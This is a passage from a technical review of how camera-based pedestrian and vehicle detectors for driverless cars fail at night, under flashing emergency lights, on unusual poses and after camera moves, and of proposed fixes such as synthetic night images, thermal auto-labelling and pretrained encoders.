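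| Detector | Trained by day, tested by day | Trained by day, tested at night | Trained on night images, tested at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestron, 2026 | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| YOLO26x, 2026 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Faster R-CNN, 2018 | 14.5 | 33.4 | 18.6 |

Training on night images closed about half of the gap between day and night for the two newer detectors, and more than three quarters of it for Faster R-CNN. Since only the training had changed, that part of the loss came from unfamiliar input. The remaining 3 or 4 points could come from lost signal, fewer night images to learn from, or harder scenes.

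The last column is the best guide to how a production car would perform at night, and its miss rate is still well above the daytime one. The final *Detection benchmark* of the Eurocity Persons Dataset, which ranks methods on separate test images, shows a similar gap. The best entry missed 4.2 per cent of these people by day and 6.6 per cent at night. That entry dates from 2020, and the night ranking has only six entries, compared with 19 for the day.

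Partly hidden people, such as someone stepping out from behind a parked car, are harder to detect, especially at night. YOLO26x missed 22 per cent of them by day and 36 per cent at night. After training on night images, it still missed 28 per cent at night.

BDD100K gives a less hopeful result. It trained Faster R-CNN separately on 30,000 daytime images, 30,000 images from other times of day, and 30,000 images chosen at random. The daytime version had an average precision of 30.6 by day and 23.6 at other times. Training on images from other times raised the second figure only to 25.3, and training on the random images raised it to 26.0, which closed about a third of the gap.

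The BDD100K score isn't directly comparable with a miss rate for pedestrians, because it covers many kinds of object and depends on how precisely boxes are placed, which noise and blur may make harder. Still, the version trained on darker images scored 25.9 on daytime images, slightly higher than its 25.3 on images like those it was trained on. Familiarity can't explain that difference, so the darker images either contained less information or showed harder scenes.

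### Do day and night images show the same people?

The best entry in the EuroCity ranking did worse at night than by day on clearly visible people, on small ones and on partly hidden ones. On the full set, however, it missed 13.9 per cent by day and 13.1 per cent at night. A likely reason is that the night images contain a smaller share of difficult cases.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a detector misses 5 per cent of easy people and 30 per cent of difficult ones by day, and 7 and 32 per cent at night. If 40 per cent of the people by day are difficult but only 25 per cent at night, the totals are

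Day: 0.60 × 5 + 0.40 × 30 = 15 per cent

Night: 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 32 = 13.25 per cent

The detector is worse at night on both groups but appears better overall. Emptier pavements, where fewer people hide one another, could produce such a difference, and so could the labels.

EuroCity's test does not count misses in regions where annotators doubted that there was a person or where the person was under 20 pixels tall. Such doubts are probably more common at night, so the test may leave out some of the people who are hardest to see. Giving annotators a daytime photograph of the same place, as was done for Dark Zurich, a set of Swiss night images, helps them identify a dark wall or pavement, but not a pedestrian who was there only at night.

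Using a detector to label test data can make the problem worse, because the people that detectors miss are the least likely to be included. *NightSteps* (2026), a dataset for predicting whether pedestrians will cross at night, used a YOLO detector to follow people through its videos. The detector lost some of them in the dark and counted them as new people when they reappeared, which left fewer usable labels. The final set has 244 crossings from six clips.

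*Cross-Domain Car Detection Using Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2019) reports that BDD100K had some day images labeled as night and some night images labeled as day, so the researchers had to sort them by eye. Such mislabeling makes the measured gap between day and night performance smaller than the real one.

Missing labels also affect training. When the EuroCity team deleted a quarter of the boxes from their daytime training set, Faster R-CNN's miss rate rose from 9.4 to 11.7 per cent. Training it on day instead of night images had raised its miss rate at night by almost 15 percentage points, so poor labels alone are unlikely to explain that increase.

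The people whom nobody can label are a more serious gap. Let u be the share of pedestrians who are invisible in the recording, and m the miss rate among the rest. If the detector also misses everyone the annotators could not see, its true miss rate is

M = u + (1 − u) × m

If u were 5 per cent (an invented figure) and m were 7 per cent, M would be 11.7 per cent, but a benchmark would report only the 7 per cent. The difference is due entirely to lost signal, and engineers cannot measure it from ordinary night images. They need another record of who was there, such as lidar data or a track test in which they know where they put the dummy.

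### Low sun, headlights and flashing lights

The EuroCity team chose a camera with 16-bit output (65,536 brightness levels) to handle the wide range of brightness in night scenes and low sun shining into the lens. They then compressed the images to 8 bits (256 levels) for the public benchmark. If those 256 levels were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over the full range, each step would be a brightness change of about 4 per cent, and a coat 10 per cent darker than the road would differ from it by only two steps. Compression can therefore discard detail that the sensor recorded, so a car that uses the full 16 bits may have more information than a detector in this benchmark.

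When low sun or an oncoming headlamp saturates pixels, the signal in them is lost. Strong flare also saturates pixels, but weaker flare over a pedestrian lowers the contrast and leaves her shape visible, so a network could learn to recognise people through it. Lens coatings reduce flare, and small scratches from everyday use add to it.

Flashing emergency lights make the flare come and go. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) used the cameras from seven driver-assistance products to film cars fitted with flashing lights. Two of the products were built into cars, a Tesla Model 3 and a model from an unnamed manufacturer, and five were add-on devices. The study ran the video through four publicly available detectors trained on everyday photographs (YOLO, Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet) rather than testing the products' own software.

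With the lights off, the detectors recognised a white Honda in the Tesla footage with a steady confidence above 0.9. With the lights on, the confidence of three of them fluctuated and sometimes dropped below 0.4. In the most striking pair of frames, SSD's confidence that the Honda was a car fell from 0.98 to 0.03.

To check that the flashing caused the swings, Feldman and colleagues pointed a light sensor at one set of lights. The lights' brightness and the detectors' confidence in video of them both had a frequency peak at about 1.3 cycles per second. The effect was much stronger in the dark. When they filmed a parked Ford from five metres away as daylight faded, Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence with the lights flashing was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in darkness. With the lights off, confidence stayed high throughout.

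The colour of the lights and the confidence threshold made a large difference. The researchers tried 14 flash patterns, seven with blue lights and seven with red and blue lights. Under the blue lights, Faster R-CNN still detected the car with a confidence above 0.9 in about 90 per cent of frames. Under the red and blue lights, its confidence fell below 0.4 in 20 per cent of frames, so with a threshold of 0.4 it would still have detected the car in the other 80 per cent.

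The dips remained when Feldman and colleagues added three common trackers to Faster R-CNN, though a tracker might be expected to bridge such gaps. They tested only one 60-second video, so the result doesn't rule out that a tracker could help. At 1.3 cycles per second, a car with two seconds left to react would also have chances to detect the vehicle between the two or three flashes in that time.

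Both causes probably contribute to failures under flashing lights. Software that removed flare and a detector retrained on images with added flashes raised average confidence by 0.20 for two of the detectors, with the same camera. The original images must therefore have contained information that the detectors weren't using, although detail in saturated areas would still be lost.

The study began with 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. Investigators had identified driver distraction as a primary cause, and Feldman and colleagues wanted to know whether the detectors could have contributed. They had no access to Tesla's detectors and warn that their results may not match what happened in those crashes. They reported their findings to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, which replied that it knew of some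 driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights. The reply is evidence of a problem in real cars, but it doesn't establish that flare was the cause.

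## How much worse do detectors perform on new poses?

The networks that Alcorn and colleagues tested in 2018 failed on nearly all randomly turned objects. Newer networks do much better, and a few recent models recognise turned objects about as well as people do. Moving the camera still greatly reduces performance, at least in simulation and on edited images. Few measurements exist for people who are lying down, crouching or using a wheelchair.

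### People and networks on rotated objects

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed 24 people and a range of networks the same computer-drawn pictures of 51 objects, including a cannon, a canoe and a fire engine. Each picture showed an object without a background, either upright or rotated in three dimensions. The viewer chose between two labels, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

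Five of the networks were large image classifiers, one trained on 3.6 billion photographs. The others were vision-language models, which take images and text as input and can answer questions about a picture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
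| Five image classifiers (mean) | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |

The choice of pictures made the classifiers look somewhat worse than they are. Ollikka and colleagues picked the rotations with the help of EfficientNet, another classifier, taking 51 that it labelled correctly and 45 that it got wrong. The five classifiers scored 80.0 per cent on the rotations that EfficientNet had labelled correctly and 54.2 per cent on the rest. EfficientNet gets only 14.5 per cent of random poses wrong, so a better estimate for random poses is

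0.855 × 80.0 + 0.145 × 54.2 = 76.3 per cent

This is still 23 points below the upright score.

The 14.5 per cent figure comes from *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022). Abbas and Deny tested 37 networks and called very large ones trained on very large datasets "quite robust". Inception-v3, the classifier in Alcorn's study, got 97 per cent of random poses wrong. The tests used different objects, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is probably too large for that alone to explain.

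The five classifiers scored between 91 and 100 per cent when Ollikka and colleagues tilted the objects only 10 degrees from upright. This supports the view that the 8-degree turns that fooled Inception-v3 are weak evidence about vehicles standing on their wheels.

With unlimited time, people took two seconds on average to answer, which is as long as the car in the earlier example has to find the woman in the dark coat. Any comparison between a network and a human driver on unusual poses therefore has to specify how long the driver looks. The short exposures in this experiment are a harsh test because a flickering pattern followed each picture and interrupted further processing in the brain. A driver who glances at an overturned van can keep thinking about what it was after looking away. The classifiers use the same amount of computation on every picture, so a longer look at the same view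 doesn't help them.

The classifiers also tended to fail on the same pictures. They all labelled a rotated stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people got it right even after seeing it for only 40 milliseconds. A second classifier would therefore catch fewer of the first one's errors than it would if the two failed independently.

### Why an unseen side is harder than a tilted picture

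If a car rolls while its front faces the camera, its image rotates but still shows the same parts. If it rolls so that its roof faces the camera, the image shows surfaces that aren't visible from street level when the car is upright. A network trained on two-dimensional views learns which images go with which label. Ordinary training doesn't require it to work out the object's three-dimensional shape and predict what the hidden sides look like.

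Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, measured which unseen orientations of an object a network can recognise. They trained networks to tell 50 aeroplanes apart, and did the same with cars and with figures made of blocks. The training images showed 10 to 40 of the objects from every direction and the rest only within a narrow range of orientations. They then tested the networks on the views of the remaining objects that were missing from the training images.

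The networks handled small turns away from a familiar view and flat rotations of the picture, but failed on most other orientations. When more of the training objects were shown from every direction, the networks improved, but mainly on flat rotations.

Cooper and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula. Any two orientations differ by a single rotation through some angle φ about some axis e. For a new orientation θ, they compared it with every orientation in the training set and calculated

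A(θ) = max (1 − φ/π)

E(θ) = max |c · e|

where c is the direction in which the camera points, and c and e both have length 1. A is close to 1 if a familiar view is only a small turn away. E equals 1 if a flat rotation of some familiar view gives the new one. Together with two similar terms for views that share an outline, these quantities predicted the networks' accuracy across orientations with a correlation above 0.8.

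Suppose a network has learned to recognise a van from every side, always upright. If the van lies on its side with its front towards the camera, the nearest familiar view is a quarter turn away, so A is 0.5, and E is 1. If its roof faces the camera instead, A is still 0.5 but E is at most 0.71, so the network is more likely to recognise the van from the front. A lorry lying on its side across a motorway shows approaching cars its roof or underside, which are harder views to recognise.

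Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested whether networks could learn about rotation from some handwritten digits and apply it to others. They trained networks on every digit at eight angles, 45 degrees apart, but left out the upright images of one digit, say the 5. The networks did well on new examples of everything they had trained on and much worse on upright 5s. More than 1,000 passes through the training data did not help.

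Perin and Deny's explanation uses a mathematical approximation in which a very wide network labels a new image by its similarity to the training images. An upright 5 may resemble an upright 3 more than it resembles a 5 tilted by 45 degrees. The other nine digits provide plenty of evidence that rotation doesn't change what a digit is, but a method based on similarity can't use it. Accuracy improved when they added more angles. With 64 angles, for instance, the nearest 5 in the training images would be less than 6 degrees away.

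This theory helps explain why Alcorn's retrained network recognised vehicles from any angle if it had been trained on them, but failed on new vehicles. It also suggests that training on enough views could greatly reduce the problem, even if the network never learned the concept of rotation.

### Large pretrained models

Gemini's 97.7 per cent fits that suggestion, but Ollikka and colleagues warn that its training data could have included the test objects, whose 3D models were available online. Later tests were harder. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), 12 vision-language models correctly judged whether an object had rotated in 87.8 per cent of cases on average, and the strongest were almost always right, but the models were poor at estimating the angle. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) reports that such models can recognise an upside-down image but often cannot predict from the upright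 image how it will look upside down.

The strongest models can therefore recognise many rotated objects but cannot reason reliably about rotation. Recognition may be enough for a car to stop for an overturned lorry, but it is less useful for judging which way a turned vehicle will move.

Image encoders, the pretrained networks that convert an image into numbers for other software to use, are closer to what a driving system needs. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) tested nine large pretrained models and found that their output becomes unstable at uncommon viewpoints and at "accidental" ones, such as a painting seen edge-on. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested whether encoders could match the parts of an object across views. DINOv3, which learned from images without human labels, did best, and SigLIP2, which learned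 partly by matching images with text, did much worse. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that encoders trained without labels capture an object's geometry better than encoders trained with labels, though larger rotations remained harder.

These studies make it likely that a detector built on a good recent encoder would do much better than YOLOv3 did in 2018, but none of them measured how often a road detector misses an overturned vehicle.

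### Why new lighting looked easy indoors

In *What makes domain generalization hard?*, Madan, You and colleagues (2022) rendered indoor scenes with new lighting, surface materials or viewpoints, changing one at a time. They reported that models "easily generalize to novel lighting" but struggle with new materials and viewpoints, whereas people did equally well on all three.

A later version of the paper, *Improving generalization by mimicking the human visual diet* (2022), examined how much it would help to make training more varied. For each kind of change, Madan and colleagues made five separate sets of conditions and kept one for testing. They trained a classifier on one to four of the others, always with the same number of images. The table shows the classifier's accuracy, in per cent, on the conditions it had not trained on.

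| Unseen change | Trained on one set | Trained on four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 85 | 94 |
| Materials | 64 | 89 |
| Viewpoint | 63 | 73 |

More variety in training removed 60 per cent of the errors on new lighting and 69 per cent of those on new materials, but only 27 per cent of those on new viewpoints. Most of the errors on new materials therefore came from narrow training. Errors on new viewpoints were harder to reduce, as one would expect from Cooper's results.

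These figures are consistent with the losses at night on roads. When Madan and colleagues repeated their experiment on photographs, they imitated new lighting by altering the white balance, which shifts the colours but keeps nearly all the detail, whereas an unlit street also removes detail. Their lighting test therefore measured the effect of unfamiliar input with very little lost signal.

The task was also easier than detection on roads, because the classifier received a picture cropped around one object, while a road detector has to find people who may be only 40 pixels tall. But viewpoint varies less on roads than it did in these rooms, since a car's cameras stay at one height and nearly all vehicles are upright. The finding that viewpoint was harder to handle than lighting therefore shouldn't be applied to driving.

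It doesn't hold in every laboratory test either. *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations* (2021), whose test objects included rendered cars, reports that networks do badly on both unseen orientations and unseen lighting, even with large training sets.

### Moving the camera

Changing the camera's position affects the whole image, including objects in ordinary positions. On a flat road, a point d metres from a camera mounted h metres above the ground appears at an angle of arctan(h/d) below the horizon. For a point 22 metres away, that angle is 3.9 degrees from a camera at 1.5 metres and 6.5 degrees from one at 2.5 metres. From the lower camera, a point at 6.5 degrees would be only 13 metres away. A network that has learned to judge distance at one camera height can therefore misjudge how far away a pedestrian is at another, even if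 it recognises her.

*End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018) reports this problem in a real car. A steering network performed worse than expected because the test car's camera was calibrated differently from the training car's. After engineers adjusted the calibration to make the images similar, the network steered the car on open roads in varied light and weather while a person controlled the speed.

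More recent tests look at detectors that place boxes in three-dimensional space. *UniDrive* (2024) reports that one such camera-only detector lost more than 10 per cent of its performance when the camera height varied between 1.4 and 2.5 metres. It failed almost entirely when the lens properties changed.

In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) replayed identical simulated traffic through 14 camera arrangements, so any difference in the results came from the cameras alone. Three of the four detectors they tested collapsed almost completely when the field of view changed. They also trained one detector on a mixture of six arrangements, without increasing the total number of images. On three new arrangements, it scored 38, 71 and 48 per cent lower than versions trained for those arrangements. These were small research models,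 and the best averaged an mAP of only 16 out of 100 even with familiar cameras. The size of the losses may therefore not carry over to a production system.

Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, tested whether displacing a car's cameras leads to worse driving decisions. They compared models that plan a path from camera images. The test images came from recorded drives, which software had redrawn as if the cameras had been elsewhere. The table gives the percentage of planned paths that would have led to a collision.

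| Model | Original cameras | Tilted 10° | Raised 1 m | Moved forward 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World4Drive | 0.26 | 0.36 | 1.29 | 6.40 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| VR-Drive | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| AD-MLP (no cameras) | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

World4Drive's rate rose about 25-fold when the cameras moved forward. VR-Drive, trained on many artificial viewpoints, stayed close to its original rate.

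AD-MLP, in the last row, plans only from the car's own recent motion, yet it beat World4Drive on the original images and followed the human driver's path more closely than any other model did. The test therefore mostly rewards continuing the car's recent motion. The models' plans also never steered the car, so the percentages are not crash rates.

Hashimoto and colleagues found that their own model had a collision rate of 5.21 per cent with the cameras moved forward. When they gave it the same images with the cameras' old position values, the rate fell to 0.29 per cent. The model could cope with the new images but failed because the new position values were unlike any in its training.

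Large-scale pretraining doesn't reliably prevent such failures. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites an evaluation of robots controlled by models built on pretrained vision-language models. Changes to the camera cut the robots' success rate from over 90 per cent to below 30. These robots handled objects rather than driving, but they show the same dependence on a familiar camera.

Changes in camera position are easier to manage for driverless cars than overturned lorries or darkness, because the maker decides where to put the cameras and can train and test with them there. Shifts of a metre or 10 degrees are more like the difference between two vehicle models than anything likely to happen to one car in use. But the results mean that a good test score for the software in one vehicle is weak evidence about the same software in another with cameras in different positions.

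### Posture, wheelchairs and children

The largest set of results on posture covers fairly ordinary differences. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in European street images, sorted by posture using joint positions marked in the images. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5 per cent of the pedestrians on average. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people with their legs apart, and it differed by 4.9 points between straight and bent elbows. People seen from the side, as most people crossing in front of a car are, had a miss rate 3.0 points higher than people facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than people facing away.

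A shortage of examples can't easily explain all of these gaps, because detectors missed people with straight elbows more often than people with bent ones, even though straight elbows were three times as common. Straight arms, closed legs and a side view all make a person's outline narrower, which may explain the gaps. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found similar gaps when they repeated the comparison on people more than 110 pixels tall, but this controls for height, not width.

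Better detectors had smaller gaps in percentage points, though not always as a share of their miss rates. At a threshold of 0.5, the best detector missed 8.1 per cent of people, with a gap of 2.1 points between people with closed legs and people with open legs. The gap was about a quarter of its miss rate, compared with 30 per cent for the average detector at the lower threshold.

Hiding a joint of the lower body, as a parked car often does, raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. This gives some reason to expect detectors to miss wheelchair users more often, since their legs are bent and may be partly behind the chair, but the study has no separate results for people who are seated, crouching or lying down. The study also excludes people less than 60 pixels tall in the image, and CityPersons excludes those under 50 pixels.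 Either limit would leave out someone lying across the road 22 metres away.

Children are the best documented of the less common groups. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four datasets and found that the miss rate was on average 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Some of the gap probably comes from size, since a 1.1-metre child appears only about two thirds as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult at the same distance. Comparing children with more distant adults of the same height in pixels would show how much. The answer would help in choosing a fix, but it wouldn't reduce the risk to a child 22 metres away, who would still appear small in the image.

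There is little data on wheelchair users. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) notes that most training data contain too few vulnerable pedestrians, including children and people with disabilities. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) reports that a specialised collection of more than 17,000 images of people with mobility aids comes entirely from indoor places such as hospitals. *PMMA* (2026) adds outdoor images of nine categories of people with mobility aids and tests seven detectors on them, but its creators recorded all the images in one car park in Montreal. The dataset is useful for comparing detectors, but it cannot establish how often a car would miss a wheelchair user in city traffic, let alone at night.

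The evidence on detecting people who are lying or falling is mostly examples. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2017) gathered 951 images of people tripping, children running into the road and similar scenes, and reserved half of them for testing. *Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception* (2024) shows frames from accident videos in which four detectors all miss a pedestrian in a distorted posture. These frames illustrate hard cases, so they show that such misses happen but not how often.

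Collections of this size are also too small to show that a detector is good. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of people lying in the road, a test would need about 300 independent examples with no misses, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. The 2017 collection has 475 test images spread over many kinds of behaviour, so it is unlikely to contain 300 of any one kind.

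## How far can the failures be repaired?

The most direct repair is to train on labelled images of the missing condition. This works fairly well for darkness. Training on real night images closed about half of the performance gap between day and night for two recent pedestrian detectors. The repair is harder for unusual poses. A team can drive through a city every night for a year without passing an overturned lorry, and Alcorn's network still got most new objects wrong after it was retrained on rendered objects in odd poses.

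Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get the same benefit with less labelling. They generate the images, label them automatically, train the network differently, or brighten the picture before passing it to the detector. None of these methods changes what the camera records, so they can only repair failures caused by unfamiliar input. Where the camera has failed to record the signal, the car needs a better camera or another kind of sensor.

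### Turning day into night

An image generator can turn a daytime street photograph into a night scene. If the people stay in the same place, the boxes drawn around them in the original still fit, so nobody has to label the new image. George and colleagues adapted a general-purpose generator to do this. During training, one penalty pushed its output towards the look of real night images. A second compared small patches of the picture before and after the change, and a third used a detector to check that pedestrians had not moved, warped or vanished.

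The table gives log-average miss rates at night, in per cent, for all labelled pedestrians, including small and partly hidden ones.

| Training images | Pedestron | YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| Day only | 20 | 19 |
| Synthetic nights | 16 | 18 |
| Synthetic nights and some real ones | 14 | 17 |
| All the real night images | 14 | 16 |

Synthetic night images alone gave Pedestron two thirds of the benefit of real ones, but gave YOLO only one third. They may also make detection at night look easier than it is, because the penalty that keeps the bounding boxes valid favours pedestrians whom a detector can still find. The generated images therefore probably contain few people who are barely visible.

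In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) simulated low light by darkening raw sensor data and adding noise that matched the camera's own. A detector performed about as well on these images as on real dark ones, so the simulated images are useful for measuring how detection declines as the light falls.

An easier option is augmentation, which alters the training images at random. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as removing features, because a network that sees the same car in many random colours learns not to rely on colour. This helps only if the random changes resemble the real change in conditions. *GIFT* (2026) lists results for Faster R-CNN on daytime street images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog. AugMix, a popular augmentation method, raised the average score on damaged images from 15.4 to 18.1 but lowered the score on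 clean ones from 42.2 to 39.5.

### Using heat to label night images

Annotators can't label people they can't see, but a thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm bodies give off, which hardly depends on visible light. People stand out better in thermal images at night because the street around them has cooled.

In *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection*, Bouzoulas, Alamikkotervo and Ojala (2025) trained a detector on daytime thermal images, ran it on night-time ones, and copied the boxes it drew around pedestrians onto colour photographs taken at the same moment through the same optics. They then used those boxes as labels to train a second detector on the colour photographs alone, so a car using it would not need a thermal camera.

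The best detector trained this way had an mAP of 44.2, compared with 39.7 for the same design trained on human labels. This is probably because the human labels included people who were almost invisible in the colour image, and a network learns little from a box around a dark patch. Even so, the best detector found only 37 per cent of the people in the test images.

In a follow-up, *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection*, Bouzoulas, Jäppinen and colleagues (2026) applied the method on ordinary roads, driving for 60 hours around Helsinki and Espoo with a thermal and a colour camera mounted side by side on the car roof. Training on 51,483 automatically labelled images raised a YOLO detector's mAP from 19.9 to 28.2. Its recall rose from 15 to 21 per cent, so it still missed nearly four people in five, many of them far away.

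A copy trained on only 441 hand-labelled images scored 18.8, slightly worse than the untouched detector. This comparison shows that a large number of automatic labels can beat a small number of human ones, but not that an automatic label is as good as a human one.

Thermal images could be at least as useful for testing, because they would give engineers a separate record of people who don't show up in the colour photographs.

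### Training for conditions nobody has recorded

Domain generalisation is the attempt to train on several conditions so that a model works in one it has never met. Many methods add a term to the training objective. One of them, CORAL, penalises differences in how the network represents images from different conditions. For two conditions, it minimises

R₁ + R₂ + λ(‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖C₁ − C₂‖²)

R is the average error in each condition, and μ and C are the mean and covariance of the network's internal features in that condition. The hope is that if the features have the same statistics by day and at dusk, a rule learned from both will also hold at night. Ordinary training leaves out the λ term and minimises only the errors.

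In their main experiment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods, including CORAL. They used seven image-classification datasets, each divided into conditions such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained on all but one condition and tested on the one left out. For each method, they tried 20 random choices of settings, such as the learning rate. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

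The way one chooses among the 20 settings matters, so they tried three. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Images used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|
| Spare images from the training conditions | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| Each training condition in turn, left out of training | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| Images from the hidden condition | 68.9 | 69.4 |

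No method beat ordinary training by more than a point. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on the datasets tested, probably because it was run with a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning. Better tuning alone might have produced some of the gains that earlier papers attributed to their methods. An engineer preparing for a condition nobody has recorded cannot use the option in the last row, because it requires images of that condition.

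Later work has changed part of this conclusion. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on five of the datasets, starting from an encoder pretrained on 400 million captioned images. Ordinary training scored 65.5 and the best specialised method scored 78.1. They used the settings recommended by each method's inventors instead of running a full search for the best ones, so the 12.6-point margin may be somewhat too large.

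However, CORAL scored only 65.0, so the gain did not come from making conditions look alike. The pretrained encoder scored 71.5 before any further training, so ordinary training made it worse by overwriting useful features. Most of the successful methods keep the network close to its starting point. They did very well on images the encoder had already associated with the right label, but much worse on the rest. On those remaining images, the best single method scored 57.1 and ordinary training scored 47.0.

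In tests on wildlife-camera pictures, no specialised method came close to replacing data from conditions missing from the training set. The best method scored 58.5 on cameras it had not trained on, while a network that had trained on images from those cameras scored 92.4.

Two other papers support the same conclusion. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) notes that combining several trained networks beats ordinary training on these datasets, but requires training all of them. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks that combine inputs such as video and sound, and call the gains from specialised methods marginal. That slightly understates the gains, since the best method raised accuracy at diagnosing motor faults from 69.9 to 78.2 per cent. But the method that did best on kitchen videos came last on motor faults, so an engineer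 could not have known beforehand which one to choose.

### Large pretrained encoders

The same approach works for detectors, and the gains at night are large. *GIFT* reports results for detectors trained only on clear daytime streets and tested on clear nights. The scores are mAP over seven kinds of road user, and a box counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

| Detector | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
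| Faster R-CNN with an ordinary encoder | 56.2 | 35.8 |
| G-NAS, the best specialised method with an ordinary encoder | 56.1 | 45.0 |
| Newer detector on DINOv2, a large pretrained encoder left unchanged | 71.2 | 59.5 |
| The same, with the encoder adjusted by the GIFT method | 76.0 | 63.3 |

The last two detectors did better at night than Faster R-CNN did by day. Most of the improvement came from the encoder, since Faster R-CNN scored 55.4 at night when it ran on DINOv2. When detecting people, the full GIFT detector's score fell by 10 per cent at night, from 80.7 to 72.6, while ordinary Faster R-CNN's score fell by 28 per cent.

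The GIFT method adjusts the encoder mainly with reflections of the form H = I − 2vvᵀ, where v has length 1. Reflections preserve lengths and angles, so the relationships the encoder learned in pretraining are mostly kept. The method added 4.8 points by day and 3.8 at night, which improved the detector but did not narrow the gap between day and night.

The detector trained only on daytime streets, but darkness was probably not new to its DINOv2 encoder, which learned from a huge collection of web images that almost certainly included night scenes. The result is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation, though still as useful to a carmaker. *VFM4SDG* (2026), which also adds features from a pretrained encoder, reports its largest improvements on rainy nights, where missed objects account for most of the losses.

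The computing power required is one obstacle. The GIFT detector processed about five images a second in its tests, half the rate of a camera running at ten frames a second. The strongest detector in *DINOv3* (2025) uses an encoder with seven billion parameters. A carmaker would probably have to train a smaller network to imitate such a model, and the smaller network could be less robust.

On daytime images with artificial damage, the heaviest random noise reduced the GIFT detector's score from 62.7 to zero, while the heaviest fog reduced it only to 55.0. Some of the loss from noise must occur because the input is unfamiliar, since averaging over neighbouring pixels would leave large objects visible. Pretraining on ordinary photographs evidently doesn't teach an encoder to do this averaging.

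### Brightening the image

Low-light enhancement turns a dark image into a brighter, cleaner one before it reaches the detector. It can't add information about the scene. If S is the scene, X the image and g(X) the enhanced image, then

I(S; g(X)) ≤ I(S; X)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Enhancement can still help by making the image more like those the detector trained on.

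Testing this properly requires photographs of the same scene by day and by night. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DarkDriving*, had an automated car follow the same routes in daylight and darkness around a closed test field, past parked cars. They matched day and night photographs taken within about 5 centimetres of each other, which gave 9,538 pairs. They trained several enhancers to turn each night image into its daytime match, and ran a YOLO detector on the enhanced images. The table shows the detector's average precision for cars at night, out of 100.

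| Image given to the detector | Detector trained on everyday photographs | Same detector, trained further on daytime images of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Original night image | 31.6 | 16.6 |
| Enhanced by LLFormer | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| Enhanced by Retinexformer | 17.3 | 21.5 |
| Enhanced by SNR-Aware | 36.3 | 55.0 |

Making an image look better to a person does not necessarily help a detector. Five of the six enhancers that Wang and colleagues tried made detection worse for the detector trained on everyday photographs. LLFormer and Retinexformer roughly halved its score, even though their images were much closer to the daytime photograph by standard measures of image quality.

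The rise from 16.6 to 55.0 is less convincing because Wang and colleagues split the images from each drive at random into training and test sets, so many test images show the same parked cars, in the same places, as the training images. SNR-Aware may have learned where the cars stood. On night images from nuScenes, a dataset recorded on public roads, SNR-Aware raised a camera-only detector's score only from 13.4 to 14.8, and the best enhancer raised it to 17.6.

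Wang and colleagues also left out the most useful comparison, a detector trained on the night images they had labelled. It is therefore unclear whether enhancement offers anything that ordinary training on night images would not.

### Adding radar, lidar or thermal cameras

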